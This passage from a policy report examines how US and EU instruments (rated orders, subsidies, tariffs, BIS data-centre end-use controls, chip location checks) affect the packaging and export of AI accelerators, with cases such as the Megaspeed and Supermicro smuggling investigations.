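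A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the act until September 2031 but allow rated orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. An earlier text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also limit control of the civilian market to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. The emergency condition may restrict presidents less than it seems to, because dozens of declared national emergencies are usually in effect at once.

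### Has the United States used the act for chips?

The Pentagon routinely places rated orders for weapons, and these orders reach the companies that supply military electronics. But there is no public record of a rated order for AI accelerators or for slots on an advanced packaging line. The recent uses that the Congressional Research Service described in August 2026 concern vaccines, medical supplies, munitions, minerals and energy.

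Two other parts of the Defense Production Act have been more relevant to chip packaging. During the car-chip shortage of 2021, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asked chip companies for data on their orders and stocks, and warned that she could use the act to compel them if they refused. Most large companies, including TSMC, responded. In March 2023 President Biden used Title III, which funds production, to declare circuit boards and advanced packaging essential to national defence. The Pentagon then awarded about $40 million to Calumet Electronics, a circuit-board maker in Michigan, for work that included package substrates.

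The government could in principle use Title III to buy packaging slots by committing to purchase a new line's output, much as Nvidia does. At present, Congress has to pass a law before such spending on one industrial shortfall can exceed $50 million. If packaging cost $1,000 per accelerator, $50 million would cover packaging for only 50,000 accelerators, excluding the dies and memory. H.R. 7688 would raise the threshold to $100 million and require only notice to Congress for spending above it.

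The administration could also ask companies to coordinate. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that in June 2026 Trump invoked the act's provision on voluntary agreements to deal with munitions shortages. Companies that join such an agreement get some protection from antitrust law, so a similar one could let Nvidia, Amkor and the memory makers plan together for a defence order. This provision does not expire on 11 December either. However, a company that expected to lose slots would have little reason to join.

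### Europe's priority orders

The European Chips Act of 2023 includes a similar power, but the European Union can use it only in a crisis. The Council, which represents the member states, must first activate a crisis stage in response to a serious chip shortage that is harming critical sectors such as health, energy or defence. The European Commission can then, as a last resort, order a plant to prioritise a particular product.

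The power covers plants with special status under the act and companies that accepted such orders as a condition of public aid. The Commission must set a fair price, and a company can ask to be excused if it lacks the capacity or would suffer an unreasonable economic burden. As in the United States, a company that obeys is not liable to its other customers. A company that refuses without a good reason can face daily penalties of up to 1.5% of its average daily turnover.

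| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The president or a delegated official finds a defence need | The Council activates a crisis stage |
| Who can receive an order | Any capable supplier in the country | Plants with special status or certain subsidies |
| Typical use | Routine military purchasing | None so far |
| Main penalty | Fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Up to 1.5% of daily turnover per day |

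The Council did not activate the crisis stage even when the Nexperia dispute threatened European car production in late 2025. The act would do little for AI developers in any case, because TSMC has no CoWoS plant in Europe. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden is building a wafer plant for older processes, with about €5 billion of German aid.

In autumn 2025, the European Commission consulted the public on a revised Chips Act, usually called Chips Act 2.0. The 2023 rules on priority orders will apply until the European Parliament and the Council adopt a replacement.

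### What American subsidies buy

The European approach ties priority orders to subsidies, so a company knows before accepting one that it may have to change its production schedule. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 has no similar condition. None of its main awards is known to give the government a claim on packaging slots, though they restrict recipients in other ways.

The Commerce Department awarded Amkor up to $407 million in December 2024 for its packaging plant in Peoria, Arizona. It also awarded SK Hynix up to $458 million for a plant in Indiana that will package HBM. TSMC's $6.6 billion award supports its Arizona wafer plants and predates its plan to package chips there. The award equals about a tenth of TSMC's 2026 capital budget, so threatening to withhold it would have limited influence on how TSMC treats its customers.

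The tax credit is worth much more to a packager than the grant. Congress raised it in 2025 from 25% to 35% of qualifying investment, but only for projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. Amkor plans to spend $7 billion in Arizona. If all of that qualified, the credit would be worth $2.45 billion, six times the grant. The credit is available to any eligible company that builds, so officials cannot use it to favour a packager that promises capacity to a particular customer.

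Recipients also agree to limit their expansion in China for ten years. They cannot increase an existing Chinese plant's capacity by more than 5%, or 10% for older kinds of chips, and the government can take back the award if they do. Commerce counts packaging as chip manufacturing, so the limits affect Amkor, which has a large plant in Shanghai. The limits keep some future capacity out of China but don't reserve any for American buyers.

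The Pentagon's Secure Enclave programme reserves capacity for the military. It gave Intel up to $3.2 billion to make chips in protected facilities. The government could fund a protected packaging line for accelerators in the same way, but it would also have to pay for idle time if military demand were small.

### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government converted most of its support for Intel into shares. It paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or about 10% of the company. The money came from $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion for the Secure Enclave program. The government also received a warrant for another 5%, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority control of its foundry business.

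The shares give Washington little formal power over Intel's packaging lines. It has no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Commerce dropped earlier project milestones at the same time, giving up some control over what Intel builds, but it kept limits on expansion in certain countries and on using the money for dividends.

Informal influence is harder to measure. The government is now a large shareholder in Intel, which supplies advanced packaging, and it also licenses the exports and taxes the imports of Intel's competitors. An official could encourage a chip designer to try Intel's packaging and mention the designer's pending export licence application in the same meeting. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and Intel would still have to decide which customers to serve first.

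### When the American plants open

Amkor plans to have 750,000 square feet of cleanroom in Peoria once both phases of the site are complete. Production is due to start in early 2028, a little more than four years after Amkor announced the project. Apple said in 2023 that it would be the plant's first and largest customer, so taxpayers are helping to build a plant whose early capacity may go largely to chips for phones and computers. Amkor's ten-year agreement with TSMC could bring in more AI work, however.

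TSMC announced two packaging plants in Arizona in March 2025, as part of a $100 billion expansion. The first is due by 2029, and TSMC has not published either plant's capacity in wafers. Its planned American investment has since grown to $265 billion, according to the Straits Times article *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*.

GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, has a five-year contract to make interposers for CoWoS, with production due to ramp up in 2028. The contract adds interposers but no capacity to bond dies and HBM to them.

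The gap between these dates limits what rated orders can do. If Amkor's Arizona plant handles only the substrate half of CoWoS in 2028, BIS could order it to put a Pentagon job first, but the dies would already have been queued for an interposer line in Taiwan. The United States will gain direct control over the whole sequence only when a company runs both halves on US soil.

### The 25% tariff on two kinds of accelerator

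Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president tax imports that threaten national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security investigated chip imports in 2025 and found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions On Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026). In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a few advanced chips and products that contain them, and left a broader tariff for later.

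The tariff applies only within two narrow bands, which Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* sets out:

- TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is in this band.
- TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and memory bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is in this one.

The tariff does not apply to a B200, which is above both bands, or to an H100, whose memory is too slow. It does cover the H200, unless the importer will use it in an American data centre that adds more than 100 megawatts of demand. Other exemptions cover repairs, research, start-ups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector.

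The duty falls mostly on H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export a product, but Braumiller Law Group's *Trade Alert* notes that the proclamation rules this out. At an assumed import value of $25,000, the duty on each H200 is $6,250. The import tariff is in effect a charge on exports to China, and it gives TSMC no reason to package Blackwells in Arizona.

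The tariff's narrow bands protect the American AI buildout more than the data-centre exemption does, although *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan 2026) treats the exemption as the main protection. If Trump removed the exemption and changed nothing else, Blackwells and Rubins would still enter duty-free because they fall outside the bands. Stan cites a technology trade association's estimate that applying the tariff to data centres would cost $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. If the $90 billion were all duty, taxed imports would have to total $360 billion, which would require a much broader tariff on chips and servers.

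Commerce was due to give the president a report on the data-centre market by 1 July, but had not published one by late August. The broader tariff had still not appeared by 26 November. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the plan as "if you build here, you don't pay", according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Officials were considering tariffs on servers and laptops, and separate rates and quotas for each country.

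### Taiwan's duty-free quota

In January 2026, before the broad tariff existed, Taiwan and the United States agreed on $250 billion of Taiwanese investment in the United States and at least $250 billion of credit guarantees (Foley Hoag, *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, 2026). In return, companies that build American chip capacity can import a certain amount without paying Section 232 duties.

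While a plant is under construction, its owner can import 2.5 times the planned capacity duty-free. After completion, the multiple falls to 1.5. If *P* is the new American capacity, the supply that escapes the duty is:

- during construction: 2.5*P* in imports
- after completion: 1.5*P* in imports + *P* made in the United States = 2.5*P*

The total stays the same, so the owner does not lose by finishing the plant. For example, if TSMC planned lines for 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in Arizona and the quota counted them, TSMC could import accelerators from 50,000 wafers a month during construction, or 490,000 accelerators a month at 9.8 per wafer.

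Imports above the quota would face a tariff of at most 15%, which would not be added to other duties. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun confirmed these terms in November, according to UDN's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅*. An earlier Taiwanese report that returning chips would face a tariff of at least 15% does not match the agreement. Most accelerators face no such tariff today.

If the 15% tariff came into effect, it could outweigh the extra cost of packaging in Arizona. On an accelerator with an import value of $30,000, the duty would be $4,500. Even if American packaging cost $1,000 more per accelerator, TSMC's customers would save money by using it. But the tariff would apply only to imports above the quota, so chips packaged in Chiayi would enter duty-free until the quota was filled.

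The incentive to build packaging plants also depends on what counts towards the quota. If wafer plants alone earn a large enough allowance, TSMC can keep packaging in Taiwan and still avoid the duty. It would have a much stronger reason to build CoWoS lines in the United States if Commerce gave packaging its own allowance, or required US packaging for a chip to count as American. UDN's *半導體赴美投資享2.5倍豁免 經部力爭晶片鏈豁免美關稅* reports that on 4 December Taiwan was still negotiating which parts of the supply chain the exemption would cover. Taiwan had also opened an $800 million financing programme for companies that want to invest in the United States.

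Taiwan's general tariff rate is 10% for now, and its economics minister expects 15% from January 2027, according to UDN's *龔明鑫：全力爭取半導體供應鏈 納入2.5倍產能豁免清單*. That date looks early, because public comment on the proposed 15% rate is open until 5 January and the final decision is due by 11 March. Chips and servers are exempt from the proposal, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*, but some parts for chip testing equipment are not, which could make an American packaging plant slightly more expensive to equip.

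Washington can also use tariff negotiations to strengthen export controls. Taiwan plans to add AI servers and leading-edge chips to its list of controlled exports, partly because of commitments it made in its February trade agreement with the United States. Shipping them to China without permission would become a crime under Taiwanese law, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. As of October, the government had not said when the change would take effect.

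### Speed, reach and cost

| Instrument | Speed | Reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rated order | Days or weeks to accept; delivery depends on chips already in production | Suppliers in the United States, and perhaps American designers' foreign output | The government pays for the goods; displaced customers bear the delay |
| European priority order | Only after the Council activates a crisis stage | Certain plants in the EU, none with CoWoS | A fair price for the goods; displaced customers bear the delay |
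| US grants and tax credits | About four years from announcement to production | New plants in the United States | For Amkor, $407 million plus up to $2.45 billion |
| Intel stake | Immediate purchase, no formal say over slots | Intel only | $8.9 billion, recoverable if the shares hold their value |
| Current 25% tariff | In effect the day after the proclamation | Two narrow bands, mostly H200s bound for China | Importers pay, and may pass it on |
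| Taiwan's quota | Has little effect until the US adopts a broader tariff | Taiwanese companies that build in the United States | Duty that the government gives up |

Of these measures, only a rated order could move one buyer ahead of another within a few months. It would work best if directed at Nvidia, because no American plant can yet carry out the whole packaging process. The subsidies and tariff terms change where capacity will be around 2029, and by then rated orders will apply to much more of it.

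### Objections and replies

Suppliers and free-market critics make roughly the same objection to all of these instruments, that officials know less than companies about who needs a product. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence until the act became a general tool for helping favoured industries. An order that put one AI developer first because its models were strategically important would fit his description well.

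The government usually replies that it needs the power before a crisis, because a voluntary queue may fail when lives are at stake. Vaccines support that argument, though prioritizing them left Tepezza patients short of their drug. The argument is weaker for AI chips, since the Pentagon's likely needs are small next to Nvidia's output and it could probably buy what it wants without a priority rating.

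When the Commission proposed priority orders in 2022, European chipmakers objected that chips are rarely interchangeable and take months to make, so a forced change of schedule could create a second shortage without ending the first. Lawmakers responded by limiting the orders to the crisis stage, requiring a fair price and letting companies ask to be excused. These safeguards make abuse less likely but don't shorten production times.

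Intel warned investors that the government's stake could harm its sales outside the United States, which made up 76% of its 2024 revenue, or expose it to foreign rules on subsidies. Lutnick defended the stake by saying that taxpayers should get something for money the previous administration had been giving away. That justifies taking shares, but it doesn't address the worry that foreign customers may trust Intel less.

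Technology companies warn that broad chip tariffs could damage America's chances of leading in AI. Lutnick replies that anyone can avoid them by building in the United States. TSMC can do that over several years, but a cloud company that needs Rubin accelerators in 2027 cannot, because no American plant will be able to package them by then. Taiwan asked in June for its quota and exemption list to be settled before any tariff begins, according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026), and Taiwan's vice premier said that a later start would be better. The longer Washington waits, the more packaging capacity Arizona will have when the tariff starts, and the less the tariff will cost American buyers of accelerators.

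## What end-use controls can and cannot detect

An end-use control requires a licence based on what the exporter knows about how, or for whom, an item will be used. This kind of rule is difficult to apply to accelerators because a packager can count the dies and memory stacks in a package but can't tell from them whether the buyer will train a frontier model, run a finished one for office workers, or rent the chip to a company in Shenzhen. Since November 2026, American rules have made accelerator sellers and data centre operators responsible for finding out the intended use.

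### Why the packager cannot know

For a training run that starts in July 2028, the packager would finish around January of that year. By then the designer may have promised the chips to a server maker, which sells to a cloud company that is still looking for tenants, and the data centre may not be open. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* relays a New York Times report about A201, a Malaysian data centre that is due to open in 2027 and expected to supply computing power to a large Chinese technology company. If TSMC packaged A201's chips in 2026, the order probably looked like any other from Nvidia.

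Even a known tenant can change how it uses a cluster, because the same accelerators can both train and run models, and an operator can switch between the two by loading different software. Training on thousands of chips needs very fast links between servers, so a visitor to the data centre might guess the cluster's purpose from its network, but the packager never sees that network.

TSMC visits American data centres, which helps it judge whether someone will use the chips, but it would not necessarily learn who the tenants are.

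### What counts as knowledge

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. The regulations do not say what percentage counts as high.

Traditionally, an exporter that saw no red flags could rely on what its customer said. A red flag, such as a buyer with no apparent use for the product, obliged the exporter to investigate. This standard works fairly well against exporters that ignore warning signs, but it gives exporters little reason to look for them.

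BIS added red flags for AI in May 2025. According to Mondaq, one is supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies, which may signal military-intelligence or weapons uses. BIS also urged exporters to examine data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough to run about 7,000 H100s at an assumed 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment.

The November 2026 rule requires more of the supplier. Before it ships accelerators to a foreign data centre, it has to work through these steps:

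1. It obtains information about the data centre's own "know your customer" checks, and keeps it in case BIS asks.
2. It confirms that those checks covered direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in, or headquartered in, Macau or a D:5 country.
3. It establishes how much computing power such customers receive or will receive.
4. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. Otherwise BIS presumes that it knew of a prohibited use.
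5. If the amount is above the threshold, it applies for a licence.

National Law Review describes this as diligence two layers deep, because the seller must know its customer's customers. Holland & Knight notes that the rule appears to cover control as well as ownership, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to avoid the checks by selling a subsidiary while continuing to direct it.

The supplier depends on documents from the data centre, which depends on documents from its tenants. If a tenant lies convincingly, the supplier may satisfy every requirement without detecting the lie. An OSAT that ships finished accelerators directly to a data centre needs the same information as any other supplier. If it ships them to a server maker that has no buyer yet, it may have no data centre to ask.

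### The threshold of 12 million TPP

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, applies anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips or servers are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. For H100s, the calculation is:

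12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

National Law Review makes the same calculation for other hardware. The last column uses the TPP of a single chip to show the computing power of 100,000 such chips.

| Accelerator | Approximate TPP | Number that exceeds the threshold | Cluster of 100,000, in multiples of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 132 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 174 |
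| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 300 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 450 |

The threshold is far below the size of a frontier cluster. In 2025 Nvidia announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 Blackwell processors for the US Department of Energy. If each processor has the TPP of a B200, a cluster at the threshold would have about 334 of them and would need about 300 days to do the arithmetic that Solstice can do in one day.

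The threshold rules out unlicensed frontier training at one site, but a company could still use a cluster of that size to train a model that was impressive two years ago. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The same work would take about five months on 758 H100s.

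At about 16 B200s per wafer, the 334 chips need 21 CoWoS wafers, or roughly nine minutes of TSMC's average output in 2026. A packager could not spot an order that small in its production figures, even if Nvidia kept the chips together.

### Linked data centres and the older 50% test

An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer's chips over several sites. BIS counts the computing power of "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance workloads or copy data so that they work as one, even if the connection is only digital. The rule also covers a customer outside the D:5 countries that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

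BIS says its 2023 rule on chips "for" companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country covers some rented computing power as well. It now reads that rule to include a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the total computing power, whatever the amount. The two tests can give different results:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s a Chinese company rents | Above 12 million TPP? | More than 50%? |
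|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | No, 9.5 million | Yes, 60% |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | Yes, 23.7 million | Yes, 75% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | Yes, 15.8 million | No, 1% |

BIS maintains that the 2023 rule always had this meaning and advises companies that violated it to disclose this. That position is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS authority over cloud access, apparently because BIS thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill. A data-centre operator that relied on the earlier advice would therefore have a reasonable defence, at least for the period before November 2026.

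Neither test covers computing power that a Chinese company rents inside the United States, because nobody exports the chips. National Law Review points out that the text refers throughout to foreign data centres.

### When the use changes after delivery

Suppose a data centre in Frankfurt buys 5,000 B200s for European customers and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer a year later. BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence first. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients of this requirement in advance.

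The responsibility therefore passes from the supplier to the operator, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. This may be awkward for operators, who can see how many chips a tenant rents but may have promised not to inspect its work. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends contracts that require tenants to describe their use, including any model training, and allow the operator to audit the tenants or end the service. BIS would still have to learn about a breach from the operator, another customer or an investigation.

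Data centres that already provided a "significant" amount of computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026. A&O Shearman notes that the rule does not define "significant" here, though 12 million TPP is a sensible guess. Legal 500 says it is also unclear what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no licence when the 90 days end. BIS threatens "future export restrictions" against operators that continue without a licence. These restrictions could stop them from getting replacement or next-generation chips.

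BIS will decide applications case by case. It has not said which facts would count in an operator's favour, so the rule might turn out to be close to a ban or fairly permissive.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

The control does not apply to computing power that a customer uses only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks videos or suggests products. A system that generates text, images, video or software does not qualify for this exemption. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the amount of computing power and the supplier's own checks.

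This exclusion depends on knowing the workload, which is the hardest fact to verify. The same chips could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, so counting them would not reveal the workload. An operator would need some record of what ran on the chips.

The exclusion may also be narrower than it looks. Katten found a passage in the rule's preamble that lets operators serving recommender systems continue for 90 days but then requires a licence. The firm advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

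### Licences for five more countries

The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if a data centre has no Chinese customers, and BIS can add other countries.

American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt from this requirement if their suppliers report to BIS, but the data-centre control still applies to them. An American cloud company can therefore receive B200s in Johor without a licence, but it needs one if it will rent more than 333 of them to Chinese companies.

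In July 2026 BIS eased controls on the United Arab Emirates and approved its government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). The data-centre control also applies to these recipients.

BIS may get some help from host countries. In November, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their graphics processor imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Inspectors could compare the two figures. If a site had imported 10,000 accelerators but used only enough power for 2,000, its operator would need to explain the difference.

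### What the Megaspeed investigation has established

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia accelerators and rents them out. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba lent it money through subsidiaries in 2024 and remains its largest customer, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

One suspicion is that Megaspeed's chips went to China, which would have been illegal without a licence. Another is that Chinese companies used chips that stayed in Southeast Asia. Whether that use broke the law before November 2026 depends largely on how one reads the 2023 rule.

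On 16 November, the US Commerce and Justice Departments published a timeline of their Megaspeed investigation, which DTL's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarizes. Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's site and Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed in their statement.

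Press reports allege much more. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* mentions an October 2025 claim that Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion worth of chips into China. It also cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary received large shipments for eight months after the "no sell" decision. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission to ship to Megaspeed. According to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), Reuters reported that a former Megaspeed executive arranged shipments worth at least $7.5 billion for Chinese companies. That figure may include chips that Chinese companies used outside China, so it does not necessarily contradict the $2 billion claim.

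Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 Nvidia said an internal review had found no evidence of diversion, but Nvidia was reviewing one of its own large customers. Singapore's police are investigating separately.

Officials also disagree about whether the government acted quickly enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell made a similar complaint in a letter reported in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. She also cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

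### The Supermicro charges and the scale of diversion

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people connected with the American server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send servers with Nvidia accelerators to China. In the indictment, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks in spring 2025. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself.

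| Case | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | About $2 billion, or at least $7.5 billion, in press reports | Criminal investigation, no charges announced |
| People connected with Supermicro | $2.5 billion in sales, at least $510 million of it sent to China | Charges |
| A man arrested in California in October 2026 | More than $300 million | Charges |
| Applied Materials (chipmaking tools) | $126 million | Settlement with BIS |

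The two departments say they have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. These figures cover only cases that investigators found and prosecutors thought they could prove.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The width of that range is probably the most informative part of the estimate. If the $7.5 billion in the Megaspeed reports is right and an accelerator costs about $30,000, including its share of the server cost, that case alone would involve about 250,000 chips over several years.

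Nvidia calls the known diversion "insignificant" compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). A diversion of 250,000 chips would be about 1% of the 26 million accelerators DIGITIMES expects the industry to ship in 2027. But it would be much larger relative to Huawei's 2025 output of around 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, especially since Nvidia's newer chips are more powerful.

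### Penalties and inspectors

Applied Materials paid BIS $252 million in February 2026 for shipping chipmaking tools to a Chinese company on the Entity List. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the maximum the law allows. Bosch voluntarily disclosed $72 million in sales to Huawei and agreed to a penalty of half that amount, $36 million. The design software company Cadence agreed to pay $95 million in 2025. None of these cases involved AI accelerators.

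A fine of twice the sale's value is severe if a violator expects to be caught. If a reseller makes a 20% profit on an illegal sale, the expected fine exceeds the profit when the chance of punishment is above 10%. A large toolmaker with American offices probably faces a higher chance. A small reseller abroad may not, and it may have no money to pay, so the prospect of up to 20 years in prison matters more than the fine to the people who run it.

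Punishment is also slow. Applied Materials shipped the tools in 2021 and 2022 and settled about four years after the last shipments. A delay that long would cover much of an accelerator's most valuable use.

BIS has few people to inspect data centres. In 2025 the same think tank reported that one export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal 2025 and about $235 million for 2026 to cover licensing, rule-writing and enforcement. The November rule adds licences for five countries, monthly reports and reviews of data centres around the world, so the bureau's workload may grow faster than its budget.

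### How a location check works

Lawmakers hope to make up for the shortage of inspectors by having the chips help report where they are. In the best-known method, a chip exchanges signals with reference servers in several places, and the servers measure how long each reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × speed of light

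A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds can be at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in southern China, nearly 2,000 kilometres away, would need at least 13 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away. The chip also needs a secret key that other hardware cannot copy, because otherwise the reply would not show which chip had sent it.

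On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out accelerators) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses server data and signal delays to assess location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It can cryptographically confirm the identity of Blackwell and Vera Rubin hardware, but it only collects data from the older Hopper generation.

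Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors, about 1% of the number that Nvidia's CoWoS wafers could have produced in 2026 alone. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties for customers that fail to comply.

A location check would be most useful for detecting resale, because a chip that should be in Johor but responds from somewhere else has clearly moved. If it stops responding, investigators at least know which site to visit. The check would not detect rented computing power, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, because the chip can stay where it should be while a Chinese company uses it.

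### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and by early November the Senate had included the bill in its annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congressional leaders have since agreed to keep it in the final text, as Eastland reported, but both chambers still have to pass the package.

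Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, expects strong political pressure on companies to verify locations properly.

The House text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Commerce could choose signal timing, but it could also accept periodic inspections or company statements. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a site might know when to expect them. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound. Commerce's rules could address it by requiring inspections at short notice.

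The bill also limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. That favours software for existing chips over new circuits, so TSMC would probably not have to change how it makes or packages chips. If the president signs the bill this month, the requirement could come as late as December 2027. It would then cover accelerators exported in early 2028 for the July 2028 training run, but not the millions exported earlier, unless their owners later transferred them.

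The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's account that Nvidia's representatives told him privately the company could do the tracking. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Since then, Nvidia has required some customers to use its own tracking software, so the claim that tracking is infeasible is now hard to defend. In September, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that signal checks were also the cheapest option, according to Infobae.

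The worry about trust is more serious. In August 2025 Nvidia publicly opposed building kill switches or backdoors into chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them and customers would lose confidence. China's internet regulator had just summoned the company over supposed security risks in the H20. The current bill would only locate chips, not disable them. Nvidia's objection would apply much more directly to a stricter bill that Foster plans for next year, which would require advanced processors to verify a licence before operating.

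### Which failures a packager could prevent

Action at the packaging plant works against lies about the chip or its designer. It does much less against lies about the buyer.

| Failure | What a packager can see | Who is better placed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A customer describes an AI chip as something weaker | The number and size of the dies, and whether there is HBM | The packager and the foundry |
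| A front company orders its own AI chip | The package, and whatever ownership records it demands | BIS, with help from the foundry and packager |
| A buyer resells finished accelerators | Nothing | The seller, customs officials and location checks |
| A data centre rents chips to a restricted company | Nothing | The operator |
| A tenant switches from running models to training them | Nothing | The operator, if it can monitor the work |

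The Sophgo orders belong in the first row, and a packager could have stopped them before Huawei had a working accelerator. The great advantage of refusing an order this early is that there is no finished accelerator to track down.

The Megaspeed and Supermicro allegations involve genuine Nvidia accelerators. Nvidia is an approved designer, so TSMC could have applied every current packaging check perfectly and still shipped the chips. BIS could try to prevent this by requiring a confirmed end user before packaging. But even if all 250,000 chips in the Megaspeed estimate had come from one year's production, they would have been only about 3% of Nvidia's accelerators that year, and the rest would also have had to wait for confirmation. The confirmed user could also resell the chips or rent them out afterwards.

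A packager could still make later checks easier by recording each chip's serial number during final testing and confirming that its secret key works. Final testing is one of the last points at which a few companies handle almost every accelerator. National Law Review does not list serial numbers among the contents of the monthly reports on the five new countries. An investigator who found an accelerator in Shenzhen could use the packager's serial number record, along with sales records from Nvidia and the server maker, to identify the first customer to receive it.

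## Alternatives to TSMC's packaging and the next bottlenecks

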